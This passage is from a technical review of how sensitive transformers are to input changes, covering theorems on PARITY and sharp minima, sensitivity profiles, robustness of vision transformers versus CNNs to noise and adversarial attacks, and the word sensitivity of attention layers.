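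A transformer whose sensitivity has fallen this far must also give different outputs. For PARITY, this follows from the Fourier expansion. A function g can have at most I[g]/n of its weight on the product of all n bits, which is where all of PARITY's weight lies. If g's weight there approaches zero, g is almost uncorrelated with PARITY, and the mean squared difference between them is at least 1 in the limit. A model that outputs 0 on every string also has an error of 1, so the alteration has removed essentially all of the transformer's ability to compute PARITY.

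For majority, FIRST and MEAN, I[f]/n goes to zero, so the theorem sets no useful lower limit on sharpness. PARITY, by contrast, has an average sensitivity proportional to n.

The order of the two limits matters because, at any fixed length, a small enough change to the parameters normally leaves every output almost the same. The change has to be smaller for longer strings, so a transformer needs more exact parameters to compute PARITY on them. Hahn and Rofin use this to explain why transformers trained on short parities fail on longer ones. But the theorem doesn't give a length at which the effect becomes large, which they list among its limitations.

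They also acknowledge that the theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path that training takes through it. Sharp minima explain failed training only if gradient descent tends towards flatter minima. There is some evidence that it does, but they do not prove this for transformers. The argument also implies that highly sensitive transformers occupy little of the parameter space, which is consistent with the low sensitivity of transformers with randomly drawn parameters. It doesn't explain why LSTMs are more sensitive, because it has no counterpart for them.

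### Measurements on short strings

To test these predictions, Hahn and Rofin trained encoders with two layers, two heads and a width of 128. For each function and each input length from 4 to 30 bits, they trained ten encoders from different random starts. They measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters. They discarded runs that ended with a mean squared error above 0.001, so the results describe only transformers that had learned their function.

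| Function | Average sensitivity | Lower limit on sharpness for long inputs | Measured change in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | n | about 1 | 0.050 |
| Majority | about 0.8√n | none | 0.0018 |
| FIRST | 1 | none | 0.00006 |
| MEAN | 1/n | none | −0.00002 (not significant) |

Sharpness rose about 28 times as fast for PARITY as for majority, and PARITY's sharpness at 30 bits was already close to the theoretical value of 1. The researchers also trained narrower models on the other three functions with much longer strings, but could not train models on PARITY at those lengths. Of the three, only majority became noticeably sharper on the longer strings.

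Corollary 5 predicts a trade-off between weight size and the logarithm of the blowup. Hahn and Rofin varied the learning rate and the weight decay (a training term that shrinks the weights) and found this trade-off for all four functions. PARITY looked like the other functions at 5 bits, but at 10, 15 and 20 bits, models that had learned PARITY needed larger weights than the others for the same blowup, as the corollary predicts.

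They also followed 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY. The loss stayed high for a while, then fell abruptly to zero. At the same moment, sharpness jumped and blowup rose slightly but suddenly. Weight decay then reduced the weights, and the blowup grew exponentially to compensate. Sharpness fell back somewhat, but even after 100,000 steps without weight decay it was far above the levels that the less sensitive functions had reached quickly. Learning PARITY therefore coincided with entering a sharp region, but because all of these runs succeeded, they can't show that sharpness is what stops other runs.

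Hahn and Rofin also tested how transformers label strings they haven't seen. They drew ten random functions on ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. They then used each trained transformer to label all 1,024 strings and treated the result as a new function. The new functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially with the smallest training sets. Finally, Hahn and Rofin trained fresh transformers on all the strings, some with the original labels and some with the new ones. The transformers trained on the new labels were less sharp.

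This is good evidence that low sensitivity and flatness occur together even where the asymptotic theorem implies little. It doesn't show whether the first transformers learned less sensitive functions because those functions have flatter minima, or for some other reason that also produces flatness.

### Writing out intermediate steps

Transformers learn PARITY well if they can use a *scratchpad*, where they write down intermediate results and read them back as input. To compute the parity of x₁, …, xₙ, the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new result tᵢ depends only on tᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ, so its average sensitivity is 2 at any input length. Hahn and Rofin prove more generally (Theorem 7) that if a transformer simulates a finite automaton and writes down its state after each symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the input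 is.

Theorem 6 then does not predict sharp minima. Consistent with this, the researchers trained an encoder-decoder transformer to write out these partial parities and found low sharpness even at about 300 bits, with no clear increase with length. Earlier theories of why intermediate steps help had not explained this case, because they implied that PARITY should also be easy to compute in one step.

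The scratchpad makes each step less sensitive, but the final answer is as sensitive as before. Flipping any input bit reverses every partial result from that point on, including the last. The theorem therefore limits what transformers can easily learn to compute in a single pass, and a model that writes intermediate steps can still respond to every bit of its input.

### The sensitivity profile

Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity is distributed over the inputs. Kövér and colleagues study the *sensitivity profile*, which lists how many strings of each length have sensitivity 0, 1, 2 and so on. PARITY and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity 0, whereas majority has exponentially many.

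They first consider layer normalisation with η above zero and parameters of bounded size. Any one flip then changes the output by at most a constant times 1/n, as in Hahn's bound. They also require a *margin*, meaning that the output must be at least a fixed amount above zero for one answer and at least that far below zero for the other. Under these conditions, every fixed transformer fails to compute any non-constant function once the strings are long enough. This applies even to majority, which transformers learn reliably at ordinary lengths, so the result does little to predict what they can learn in practice.

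The more informative results assume η = 0. Theorem 4.5 concerns a transformer whose parameters are random draws from a bounded region. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large n, it has at least

n^((d − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0. According to Corollary 4.6, almost every choice of parameters therefore fails, at any fixed margin and at all sufficiently large lengths, to compute a function with fewer such strings. "Almost every" has its technical meaning here: the exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space.

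The new theorem strengthens the earlier work in two ways. It covers nearly the whole parameter space, while Theorem 6 shows only that the near neighbours of a transformer computing a sensitive function behave differently. It also rules out FIRST and parities of a few bits on long enough inputs, which an argument from average sensitivity can't do. It doesn't rule out Majority, because Majority is insensitive on so many strings. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the transformers computing Majority fill a region of positive volume.

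A calculation in the paper shows that random transformers are more likely to have insensitive strings than random Boolean functions are, so the result can't be explained just by most functions having them. In a random Boolean function, a given string has sensitivity 0 with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ strings, so the expected number of insensitive ones is 1, and the chance that there is at least one is about 63 per cent. For random transformers on long enough inputs, the theorem puts this chance at 100 per cent.

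"Long enough" can be very long. With a width of 128 and two layers, the exponent is 26.75, and the formula gives a number larger than the total number of strings of length n until n passes 200. The experiments by Kövér and colleagues used 100 bits and a small positive η, so they check the general picture but don't test the theorem directly. Their transformers learned FIRST and majority perfectly, but those trained on PARITY did not reach the right sensitivity profile.

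The paper describes functions such as FIRST as "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. This is stronger than what it proves, because its theorem is about randomly drawn parameters, not trained ones. The researchers cite theoretical work that links the volume a function occupies to how well trained networks generalise to it, but acknowledge that the link is not exact.

### Fragile parameters and vulnerable inputs

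Hahn and Rofin call sensitive transformers "brittle", which in their theorem means that small changes to the parameters alter what the model computes. The word also suggests weakness against attack, but an adversarial example changes the input rather than the parameters.

A model can be sensitive to small changes in its parameters without being vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and vice versa. A transformer that computes PARITY perfectly has sharply tuned parameters but no adversarial examples. The reverse is possible for AND, because Theorem 6 sets no useful lower bound on sharpness even though flipping any bit of the all-ones string changes the output. A model that responds to one fixed trigger word is closer to AND than to PARITY, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that the trigger is hard to learn. A trigger defined by the parity of many bits would probably be hard to learn.

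The implication also holds in only one direction. High average sensitivity forces sharp minima on long inputs, but flat minima needn't produce a model that resists deliberately chosen changes to its input. Whether flatter models are more robust is an empirical question, which researchers have studied mostly in image classifiers.

The results on random transformers have a similar limit. Kövér and colleagues' proof of Theorem 4.5 shows that any particular long string is very likely to have low sensitivity in a randomly drawn transformer. That guarantee applies only to a string chosen before the parameters are drawn. An attacker chooses the string afterwards and can use the finished model to search for one of the exceptions.

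The transformers in the theorem also differ from those that people attack. Hahn and Rofin analyse encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and functions with a single output. Most current language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and they produce long sequences of tokens. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders have the same limits, and suggest that sequences of outputs may need a different measure of sensitivity.

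## Sensitivity and robustness in image and text classifiers

The neighbours of a bit string are easy to list because each bit has only one other value. Images and text have no such list, so measuring sensitivity on them requires a definition of a small change. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose one and used it to compare transformers with several other kinds of network. They argue that transformers' bias towards low sensitivity extends to images and text, and that it could explain why transformers are more robust to blur and noise in images.

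### Noise on one patch or one word

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. For inputs of T tokens, Vasudeva and colleagues define sensitivity as

S = average over inputs of (1/T) · (number of positions at which disturbing the token changes the prediction)

Token-wise sensitivity is measured here as the probability that adding noise to one random token of a random input changes the predicted class. The researchers add Gaussian noise to all the numbers in one image patch or one word's embedding. They preferred noise to replacing the token because a random replacement may be nothing like the original, whereas flipping one bit of a binary input gives an immediate neighbour. The variance of the noise determines how far the noisy input tends to be from the original.

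For text, this neighbourhood is large. The researchers layer-normalise the embeddings, which gives their entries a variance of about 1, and then add noise with a variance of 15, so the noise is nearly four times the typical size of the signal. (A variance of 4 led to similar conclusions.) The resulting vector will rarely match any word in the vocabulary, so nobody could produce it by editing the text.

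They took their main measurements on training examples, because they wanted to know which function each network prefers among those that fit the data.

### Transformers compared with other networks

Most of the image models compared with transformers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across the image. The comparison also included multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks with neither filters nor attention. The two text datasets, MRPC and QQP, contain pairs of sentences and pairs of questions, respectively, and the task is to decide whether the two in each pair mean the same thing.

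| Dataset | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ViT-small 0.0050, ViT-simple 0.0014 | DenseNet-121 0.3673, ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ViT-small 0.0147 | ResNet-18 0.0516 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ViT-small 0.0098 | CNN 0.0453, MLPs 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ViT/L-16 0.0191 | ConvNext 0.0342 |
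| MRPC | RoBERTa 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP | RoBERTa 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

On CIFAR-10, noise in one patch changed ViT-small's prediction once in 200 attempts and ResNet-18's once in 12. The networks had similar training accuracy, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the transformers' lower sensitivity. ConvMixer cuts images into patches as a ViT does but uses convolutions instead of attention. It was as sensitive as ResNet-18, so cutting images into patches can't be what makes ViTs less sensitive. The transformer's depth, its number of attention heads and the choice between two common optimisers made little difference.

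The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, where ConvNext was less than twice as sensitive as the transformer. Both were large pretrained models, and ConvNext is a convolutional network that borrows several design features from transformers. The two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also differed in sensitivity by a factor of more than four, so the distinction between convolutional networks and transformers leaves much of the variation unexplained.

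The text results seem to conflict with those of Bhattamishra and colleagues, who randomly replaced words in film reviews and found that transformers were no less sensitive than LSTMs. Vasudeva and colleagues used different datasets and a different disturbance, either of which could explain the disagreement. They trained both architectures from scratch with the same number of layers, which rules out pretraining as the cause of their result. The LSTMs were most sensitive to the last tokens of the input. RoBERTa's sensitivity was fairly even across positions, apart from a special token at the start whose vector gathers information for the final prediction. A version of RoBERTa without softmax in its attention layers was even less sensitive, scoring 0.001 on MRPC and 0.02 on QQP. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that softmax encourages attention to concentrate on particular tokens.

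The advantage is also larger when noise disturbs one token at a time. Haris and colleagues prefer to disturb all inputs at once, and Vasudeva and colleagues tried this too, with weaker noise. ResNet-18 was then about twice as sensitive as ViT-small (0.0172 against 0.0082), compared with 17 times as sensitive when the noise was in single patches. On QQP, the ratio of LSTM's sensitivity to RoBERTa's fell from 3 to about 2.2. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore prefer single-token noise, because it separates the architectures more clearly. That is a reasonable choice for comparing architectures but a weaker one for explaining robustness, since blur or fog affects the whole image.

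### Low sensitivity without few tokens

A function that depends on few tokens often has low sensitivity, so a network that seems to prefer low-sensitivity functions may actually prefer functions of few tokens, or the reverse. Vasudeva and colleagues built an artificial dataset to separate these two preferences. Each input contains one or more copies of a marker token that always matches the label, some common tokens (most of which are associated with the correct label), and some irrelevant tokens. A model can classify every input correctly by finding the marker or by taking a majority vote of the common tokens.

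In one setting, each input has three copies of the marker, and the common tokens favour the correct label by three to two. Replacing one token cannot outweigh three markers, so the marker rule has sensitivity 0. It can overturn or tie the vote, so the voting rule has sensitivity 0.29. In another setting, each input has one marker and the vote is twelve to five. The voting rule then has sensitivity 0, and the marker rule has sensitivity 0.034.

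The researchers tested a small one-layer transformer on inputs with the opposite label's marker to see which rule it had learned. In the first setting, accuracy fell to 0, so the model had relied on the marker. In the second, accuracy stayed high, so the model had relied on the vote, although a rule based on fewer tokens was available. The model learned the less sensitive rule in both settings and in four more variants.

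However, the experiment doesn't separate low sensitivity from a preference for strong evidence. The less sensitive rule also had the larger lead in both settings: three markers against a lead of one vote in the first, and a lead of seven votes against one marker in the second. A learner that followed the stronger signal would have made the same choices.

The first setting also shows that a model with a sensitivity of 0 can still be misled by changing several tokens at once. No change to a single token could mislead a model that followed the marker rule, but swapping the three markers together made it wrong every time.

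Other networks favour simple features too. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) describes a test with images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR photograph, either of which predicted the label. Both transformers and CNNs relied on the digit. For nearly all the models, randomising the photograph barely changed accuracy, while randomising the digit reduced it to about 50 per cent, chance level.

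### Common corruptions and two interventions

CIFAR-10-C is a standard set of CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions, such as blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortions. Vasudeva and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on 14 types of corruption. The two ViTs were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all of them. The ViTs did better on several weather and digital corruptions as well as on noise, where one would expect an advantage because the sensitivity measure uses noise.

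Independent evidence supports this advantage. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained a transformer called DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 of similar size for the same number of epochs, until both classified about 77 per cent of clean ImageNet images correctly. DeiT-S did 9.9 points better on the corrupted version of ImageNet, and after further tests they credited the transformer's architecture. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, showed that attention isn't necessary for this robustness. They built CNNs that cut the image into patches, used larger filters and had fewer activation and normalisation layers. These networks were at least as robust as transformers on images unlike the training data.

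A comparison of four networks can't show that low sensitivity causes robustness, because the networks differ in many other ways. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore kept the architecture fixed and lowered the sensitivity of ViT-small by two methods:

- In augmentation, they added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to training images and kept the labels.
- In regularisation, they added noise with a variance of 1 to one random patch and penalised the squared difference between the model's outputs on the original and the noisy image.

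Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on various corruptions, especially noise and blur. This shows that training can make the same architecture less sensitive and more robust, which the comparison between architectures could not show.

This still doesn't isolate sensitivity as the cause, because both methods train the model on noisy images, and the model may simply have learned to handle noise. Noise was among the corruptions with the largest gains, which fits this explanation at least as well. A better test of the original claim would be to apply the penalty to a ResNet until its sensitivity matched a ViT's, and then compare the two on weather corruptions. Training on noise can also lead transformers to learn a simpler rule than the correct one, as Peters and colleagues found.

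The regularised model also lay in a flatter part of the loss landscape. When Vasudeva and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of both models, the average change in the output was 39.2 without regularisation and 9.0 with it. The share of predictions that changed dropped from 53 to 40 per cent, which is probably the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. Both drops are in the direction expected from Hahn and Rofin's theorem that highly sensitive functions have sharp minima.

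For a linear model the link is exact at any one input. If the output is θ·x, changing the input by Δx has the same effect as changing the parameters by Δθ = (θ·Δx / ‖x‖²)x, because

θ·(x + Δx) = (θ + Δθ)·x

A transformer isn't linear, so there the link has to be measured.

### A bound on the effect of random noise

Vasudeva and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that low sensitivity gives robustness. Their Proposition 2.2 concerns a random bit string x and the noisy copy y used to define noise stability, which keeps each bit with probability ρ. For a Boolean function f with maximum sensitivity ms(f), it gives

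Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(y) ] ≤ ½ (1 − ρ^(ms(f)²))

The bound follows from Huang's theorem, which limits each product in the Fourier expansion to ms(f)² bits. Noise stability is therefore at least ρ^(ms(f)²), which is equivalent to the bound.

At ρ = 0.9, each bit flips with probability 0.05. If the maximum sensitivity is 2, the exponent is 4 and the output changes with probability at most 0.17. For three-bit majority, which has this maximum sensitivity, the actual probability is 0.07. If the maximum sensitivity is 10, the exponent is 100 and the bound is 0.49999, which is practically no guarantee because two independent coin tosses disagree half the time. A classifier that reads hundreds of tokens could easily have a maximum sensitivity above 10.

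Average sensitivity gives a better bound. Noise stability is the average of ρ^|S| under the Fourier weights, and average sensitivity is the average of |S| under the same weights. Because ρ^k is a convex function of k, the average of ρ^|S| is at least ρ^I[f], so

Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(y) ] ≤ ½ (1 − ρ^I[f])

This bound is never weaker than Proposition 2.2, since I[f] can't exceed ms(f), and it doesn't need Huang's theorem. For a function with a maximum sensitivity of 10, it gives at most 0.33. The difference is greatest for functions such as AND on twenty bits, whose maximum sensitivity is 20. Proposition 2.2 allows the output to change half the time, while this bound limits the probability to about two in a million.

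Low average sensitivity is therefore enough for robustness to random noise, but neither bound applies to a change that someone has chosen.

The other theoretical result, Proposition 2.1, concerns what transformers learn first. In an approximation for very wide networks, a network learns each product of bits at a rate set by that product's eigenvalue. For a simplified transformer without softmax, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree (the number of bits in the product) to the next, or from one odd degree to the next, so shorter products are learned at least as fast as longer ones of the same parity. They conclude from the two propositions that transformers have low sensitivity and are therefore more robust. But a preference for low degrees would at most keep average sensitivity low, while Proposition 2.2 requires low maximum sensitivity. The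 argument works better if both steps use average sensitivity, but it is then plainly about random noise.

### Deliberate attacks on image classifiers

Attacks on image classifiers usually have a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which people barely notice.

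A deliberately chosen change to an image can shift a classifier's output far more than a random change of the same size. Suppose the output responds about linearly to small changes, and let gᵢ be its rate of change with respect to the i-th of the image's d colour values. Changing each value by +ε or −ε at random typically shifts the output by ε·√(Σ gᵢ²). An attacker who knows the network can choose the signs so that every change pushes the output in the same direction, which shifts it by ε·Σ|gᵢ|. If the rates are all of similar size, the second shift is about √d times the first. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the attacker gains a factor of up to 388, and a model that passes every test with random noise could still fail against an attack of the same size.

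Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, reported that vision transformers (ViTs) resist attack better than convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. They measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
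|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, trained for flat minima | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% | 0.1% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The plain ViTs had a large advantage at the smallest budget, but that budget is only a quarter of one pixel-value step in an ordinary image file. At two and a half steps, none of the models had useful accuracy. Swin-S, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, did worse than both CNNs at the smallest budget. Shao and colleagues used published models that their designers had tuned separately, so the models differ in training as well as architecture.

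A model trained for flat minima resisted weak attacks better than an ordinary ViT-B/16, but the protection disappeared at an attack strength of 0.01. The comparison doesn't show clearly whether flat minima caused the protection, because the flat model was trained from scratch and the ordinary one had been pretrained on 14 million images.

The ViTs' advantage seems to be in resisting changes to fine detail. Shao and colleagues filtered the attack to leave only rapid variations between neighbouring pixels. At a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 33.4 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 3.3 per cent for ResNet50-32x4d. When only slow variations remained, the ResNet was slightly more accurate, at 59.0 per cent against the ViT's 55.8. However, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, reports that ViTs lose more accuracy than ResNets when an attack shifts the phase of the waves that make up an image.

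There is one established way to turn robustness to random noise into a guarantee against chosen changes. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change of length less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Length here is the square root of the summed squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is 0.32.

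Shao and colleagues put a trained noise-removing network in front of each classifier and applied this method. At a radius of 0.5, they guaranteed a correct answer on 39.7 per cent of images for ViT-S/16, 34.8 per cent for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8 per cent for ResNet-50. A change of that length, spread evenly over an ImageNet input, alters each value by 0.0013, so the guarantee covers evenly spread changes only if they are very faint. Much of the performance depended on the noise remover. Without it, ViT-S/16 classified only 5 per cent of the noisy images correctly and the ResNets 6 per cent, so the ViT had no advantage under heavy noise across the whole image.

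### Attacks after comparable training

Bai and colleagues tested whether the transformer's advantage under attack remains when the models have similar size, training time and clean accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8. At 4/255, both models' accuracy fell to 0. To compare them at that budget, the researchers used *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

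| Adversarially trained model | Type | Study | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | CNN | Bai and colleagues | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | CNN | Bai and colleagues | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | Bai and colleagues | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| ResNet101 | CNN | Mao and colleagues | 69.5% | 41.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | CNN | Mao and colleagues | 67.7% | 41.7% |
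| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Mao and colleagues | 70.6% | 43.0% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | Mao and colleagues | 75.1% | 47.4% |

The transformer initially led by nine points, but the lead disappeared when Bai and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function transformers normally use. The architectures still needed different optimisers and image augmentation. DeiT-S scored 8.4 points lower against a related attack when trained with the CNN's recipe, and ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. A perfectly matched comparison may therefore not exist, but this one provides no evidence that attention itself protects against attack.

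Patch attacks are the closest counterpart to token-wise sensitivity, because they alter a few regions of an image and leave the rest unchanged. Bai and colleagues used one that covered up to 10 per cent of the image with optimised textures. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7 per cent accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7 per cent. The transformer's apparent advantage came from its training images. DeiT-S was trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into the training images. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, it reached 49.1 per cent, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised this to 52.4 per cent.

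*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) also reports that individual ViTs were as vulnerable as CNNs to six attacks by an adversary who knows the model's parameters. But adversarial examples made for one type of model often failed against the other, so a combination of both resisted attackers who had no access to the models' parameters.

The more recent results in the table come from *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of robust models and tests. Its best transformer scored about six points higher than its ResNet101. The CNNs were trained for 90 epochs with simple augmentation, and the ViTs for 300 epochs with much stronger augmentation and a different optimiser, so the difference can't be credited to architecture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) has the same limitation, since its ResNet-101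 was trained on a shorter schedule than its two transformers and its ConvNeXt-L. In February 2025, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranked both ConvNeXt-L, a CNN, and Swin-L, a transformer, among the top 24 ImageNet models for robustness to this kind of attack.

Training on noise, which lowered ViT-small's sensitivity, may also offer some protection against attack. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that noise inside the network and Gaussian noise on the training images worked better together than either did alone, especially against strong attacks. ViTs were most robust at an intermediate noise strength, and their accuracy on clean images fell as the noise grew. When the study used adversarial training for comparison, a larger share of adversarial examples tended to increase robustness but reduce accuracy on clean images.

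In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a ViT classified clean images of skin disease more accurately than two CNNs, ResNet-50 and VGG16, but was less accurate than both under attack. Adversarial training raised the ViT's accuracy on attacked images from 27.6 to 90.0 per cent.

*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) describes an attack on the internal representations of medical ViTs rather than their final outputs. The researchers used the network's gradients to alter an image imperceptibly until its representation matched that of a quite different image. Any classifier that used only this representation would have to treat the two images alike.

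## Dependence on a few tokens

A language model must be sensitive to some words, because a single word often determines the correct answer. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, give an example with Llama2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023. They gave it a hostile film review and told it to reply "Yes" if the review was positive and "No" otherwise. The model replied "No". When they changed "positive" to "negative" in the instruction, it correctly replied "Yes". To study whether attention makes such responses easier than ordinary fully connected layers do, they compared the two kinds of layer with random weights, before any training.

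### Word sensitivity

A text of n tokens enters a layer as a table X with n rows, each an embedding of d numbers. Bombari and Mondelli scale every embedding to length √d. Write Xⁱ(Δ) for the same text with a vector Δ added to the i-th embedding. The *word sensitivity* of a layer φ is the largest relative change in its output that altering one embedding can cause:

S(X) = max over i and Δ of ‖φ(Xⁱ(Δ)) − φ(X)‖ / ‖φ(X)‖, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ √d

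The double bars denote length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If S(X) is 0.1, changing one token can move the output by at most a tenth of the output's length. Like maximum sensitivity, this is a worst-case measure, but it measures how far the output moves, not whether a decision changes.

A fully connected layer takes all n·d numbers as one long vector, multiplies it by a matrix and applies a simple function to each result. The whole input has length √(nd), and altering one token changes it by at most √d, so the relative change in the input is at most 1/√n. A random matrix with enough rows stretches no vector by more than a constant factor, so the output's relative change is at most a constant times 1/√n. Altering m tokens raises this bound to a constant times √(m/n), so as texts get longer, the effect shrinks toward zero unless the altered tokens remain a fixed share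 of the text. The proven bound grows exponentially with depth, but in simulations with two, four and eight layers the sensitivity still fell quickly with length.

In the attention layer, each position outputs a softmax-weighted average of all the embeddings. The score that position j gives to position k is xⱼ·W·xₖ/√d, where W is a random matrix and d is the embedding dimension. These scores vary about as much as standard normal draws, so attention starts out spread over many tokens. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the layer's word sensitivity nevertheless stays above a positive constant as the text length n grows, if d grows somewhat faster than n.

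### How one token captures the attention

Changing token i by Δ adds xⱼ·W·Δ/√d to the score that every other position j gives it. The proof constructs a Δ that makes this term large for many positions at once.

It starts with a vector δ of length √d in the span of the n embeddings. This space has at most n dimensions, so a randomly chosen δ has an inner product of about d/√n, positive or negative, with a typical embedding. Some δ therefore has inner products of this size with a constant fraction of the embeddings, and reversing its sign if necessary makes enough of them positive. Because W roughly preserves lengths and angles, setting Δ to a multiple of Wᵀδ raises the scores of those positions by about √(d/n).

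The theorem assumes that n is at most a constant times d/(log d)⁴. The scores for the altered token i then rise by at least a constant times (log d)², while the scores for the other tokens almost certainly stay below log d. After the softmax exponentiates the scores, the altered token's term is about d^(log d), and the other terms add up to at most n·d, a vanishing share of the total. A constant fraction of the positions therefore give nearly all their attention to token i, and each outputs a near copy of that token's altered embedding.

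The argument still has a gap, because the original outputs might already have been close to that embedding. Bombari and Mondelli close it by constructing two suitable changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, that lie far apart. An output cannot be close to both resulting embeddings, so at least one of the changes moves a constant fraction of the n outputs by a distance of order √d. The total change is then of order √(nd). The original output has norm at most √(nd), so the relative change does not shrink as n grows.

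The exponential in the softmax is essential to concentrating attention on a few tokens. Suppose one token has a score of 10 and 99 others have standard normal scores. With the softmax, the first token typically receives about 99 per cent of the weight. With a ReLU version, which sets negative scores to zero and divides by the sum, it receives about 20 per cent.

### The length condition and the tests

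Bombari and Mondelli call their condition reasonable because the maximum text length is often below the embedding dimension. They cite 512 tokens against 768 dimensions for BERT-Base, a 2018 encoder, and 4,096 against 5,120 for Llama 2. This comparison leaves out the logarithmic factor in the condition. With d as the embedding dimension, d/(log d)⁴ is about 0.4 for BERT-Base and just under 1 for Llama 2, so with a constant of 1 the theorem would not cover even a two-token text. The constant is unspecified, so the theorem gives no length limit for any real model. Many current models also accept texts far longer than their embedding dimension.

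The evidence for real text lengths therefore comes from the experiments. Bombari and Mondelli took BERT-Base embeddings of IMDB film reviews, cut them to 192, 384 or 768 dimensions, and used gradient ascent to find the Δ that most changed each layer's output. The fully connected layer's sensitivity fell with text length at the same rate for all three dimensions. The attention layer's sensitivity stayed above 1 even for long texts, so the change in its output was larger than the original output. With ReLU in place of the softmax, sensitivity was lower and seemed to fall with length.

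These results are stronger than the proof alone suggests. At 768 dimensions and 200 tokens, √(d/n) is only about 2, which multiplies a token's weight by about seven, not enough for it to dominate 200 others. The proof must hold even for embeddings that point in unrelated directions. If real embeddings share a common direction, a single Δ can align with nearly all of them, which may explain the stronger results.

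They also tested the complete, pretrained BERT-Base on the roughly 200-token abstract of their own paper. They shifted the 42nd token's embedding in the direction that would attract the most attention, according to the first layer's weights. The first layer's output changed greatly, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The test covered only one token in one text, but it shows that training had not removed the effect.

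These altered embeddings don't have to belong to real words. The definition even excludes many real replacements, because two embeddings of length √d are within √d of each other only if the angle between them is at most 60 degrees. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) describes a test with real tokens in BERT. For 500 texts, the researchers selected the five tokens whose replacement disturbed the input least. The distance between the original and altered texts still grew at every layer except the last. The effects of real replacements can thus spread through a network too, though the researchers looked for the mildest replacements rather than the most powerful.

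### Why the 1/n bound still holds

Hahn's bound of a constant times 1/n on the effect of one changed token seems to contradict a word sensitivity that never shrinks. The difference lies in the constant. If every attention score lies between −A and A, the largest weight that any token can receive is

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)·e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1)

For A = 5, the bound permits a weight of up to 99.6 per cent in a text of 100 tokens and up to 2 per cent in a text of a million. It meaningfully limits the weight only in texts much longer than e^(2A) tokens. In Bombari and Mondelli's theorem, the altered token's score grows like (log d)², and d grows with n, so e^(2A) grows faster than n and the bound never meaningfully limits the weight.

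Hahn keeps the model fixed as the text grows, whereas Bombari and Mondelli widen the embeddings. If the model stays fixed, their condition eventually fails and Hahn's bound applies. Hahn also considers tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while Bombari and Mondelli allow any vector of limited norm, chosen after seeing the weights.

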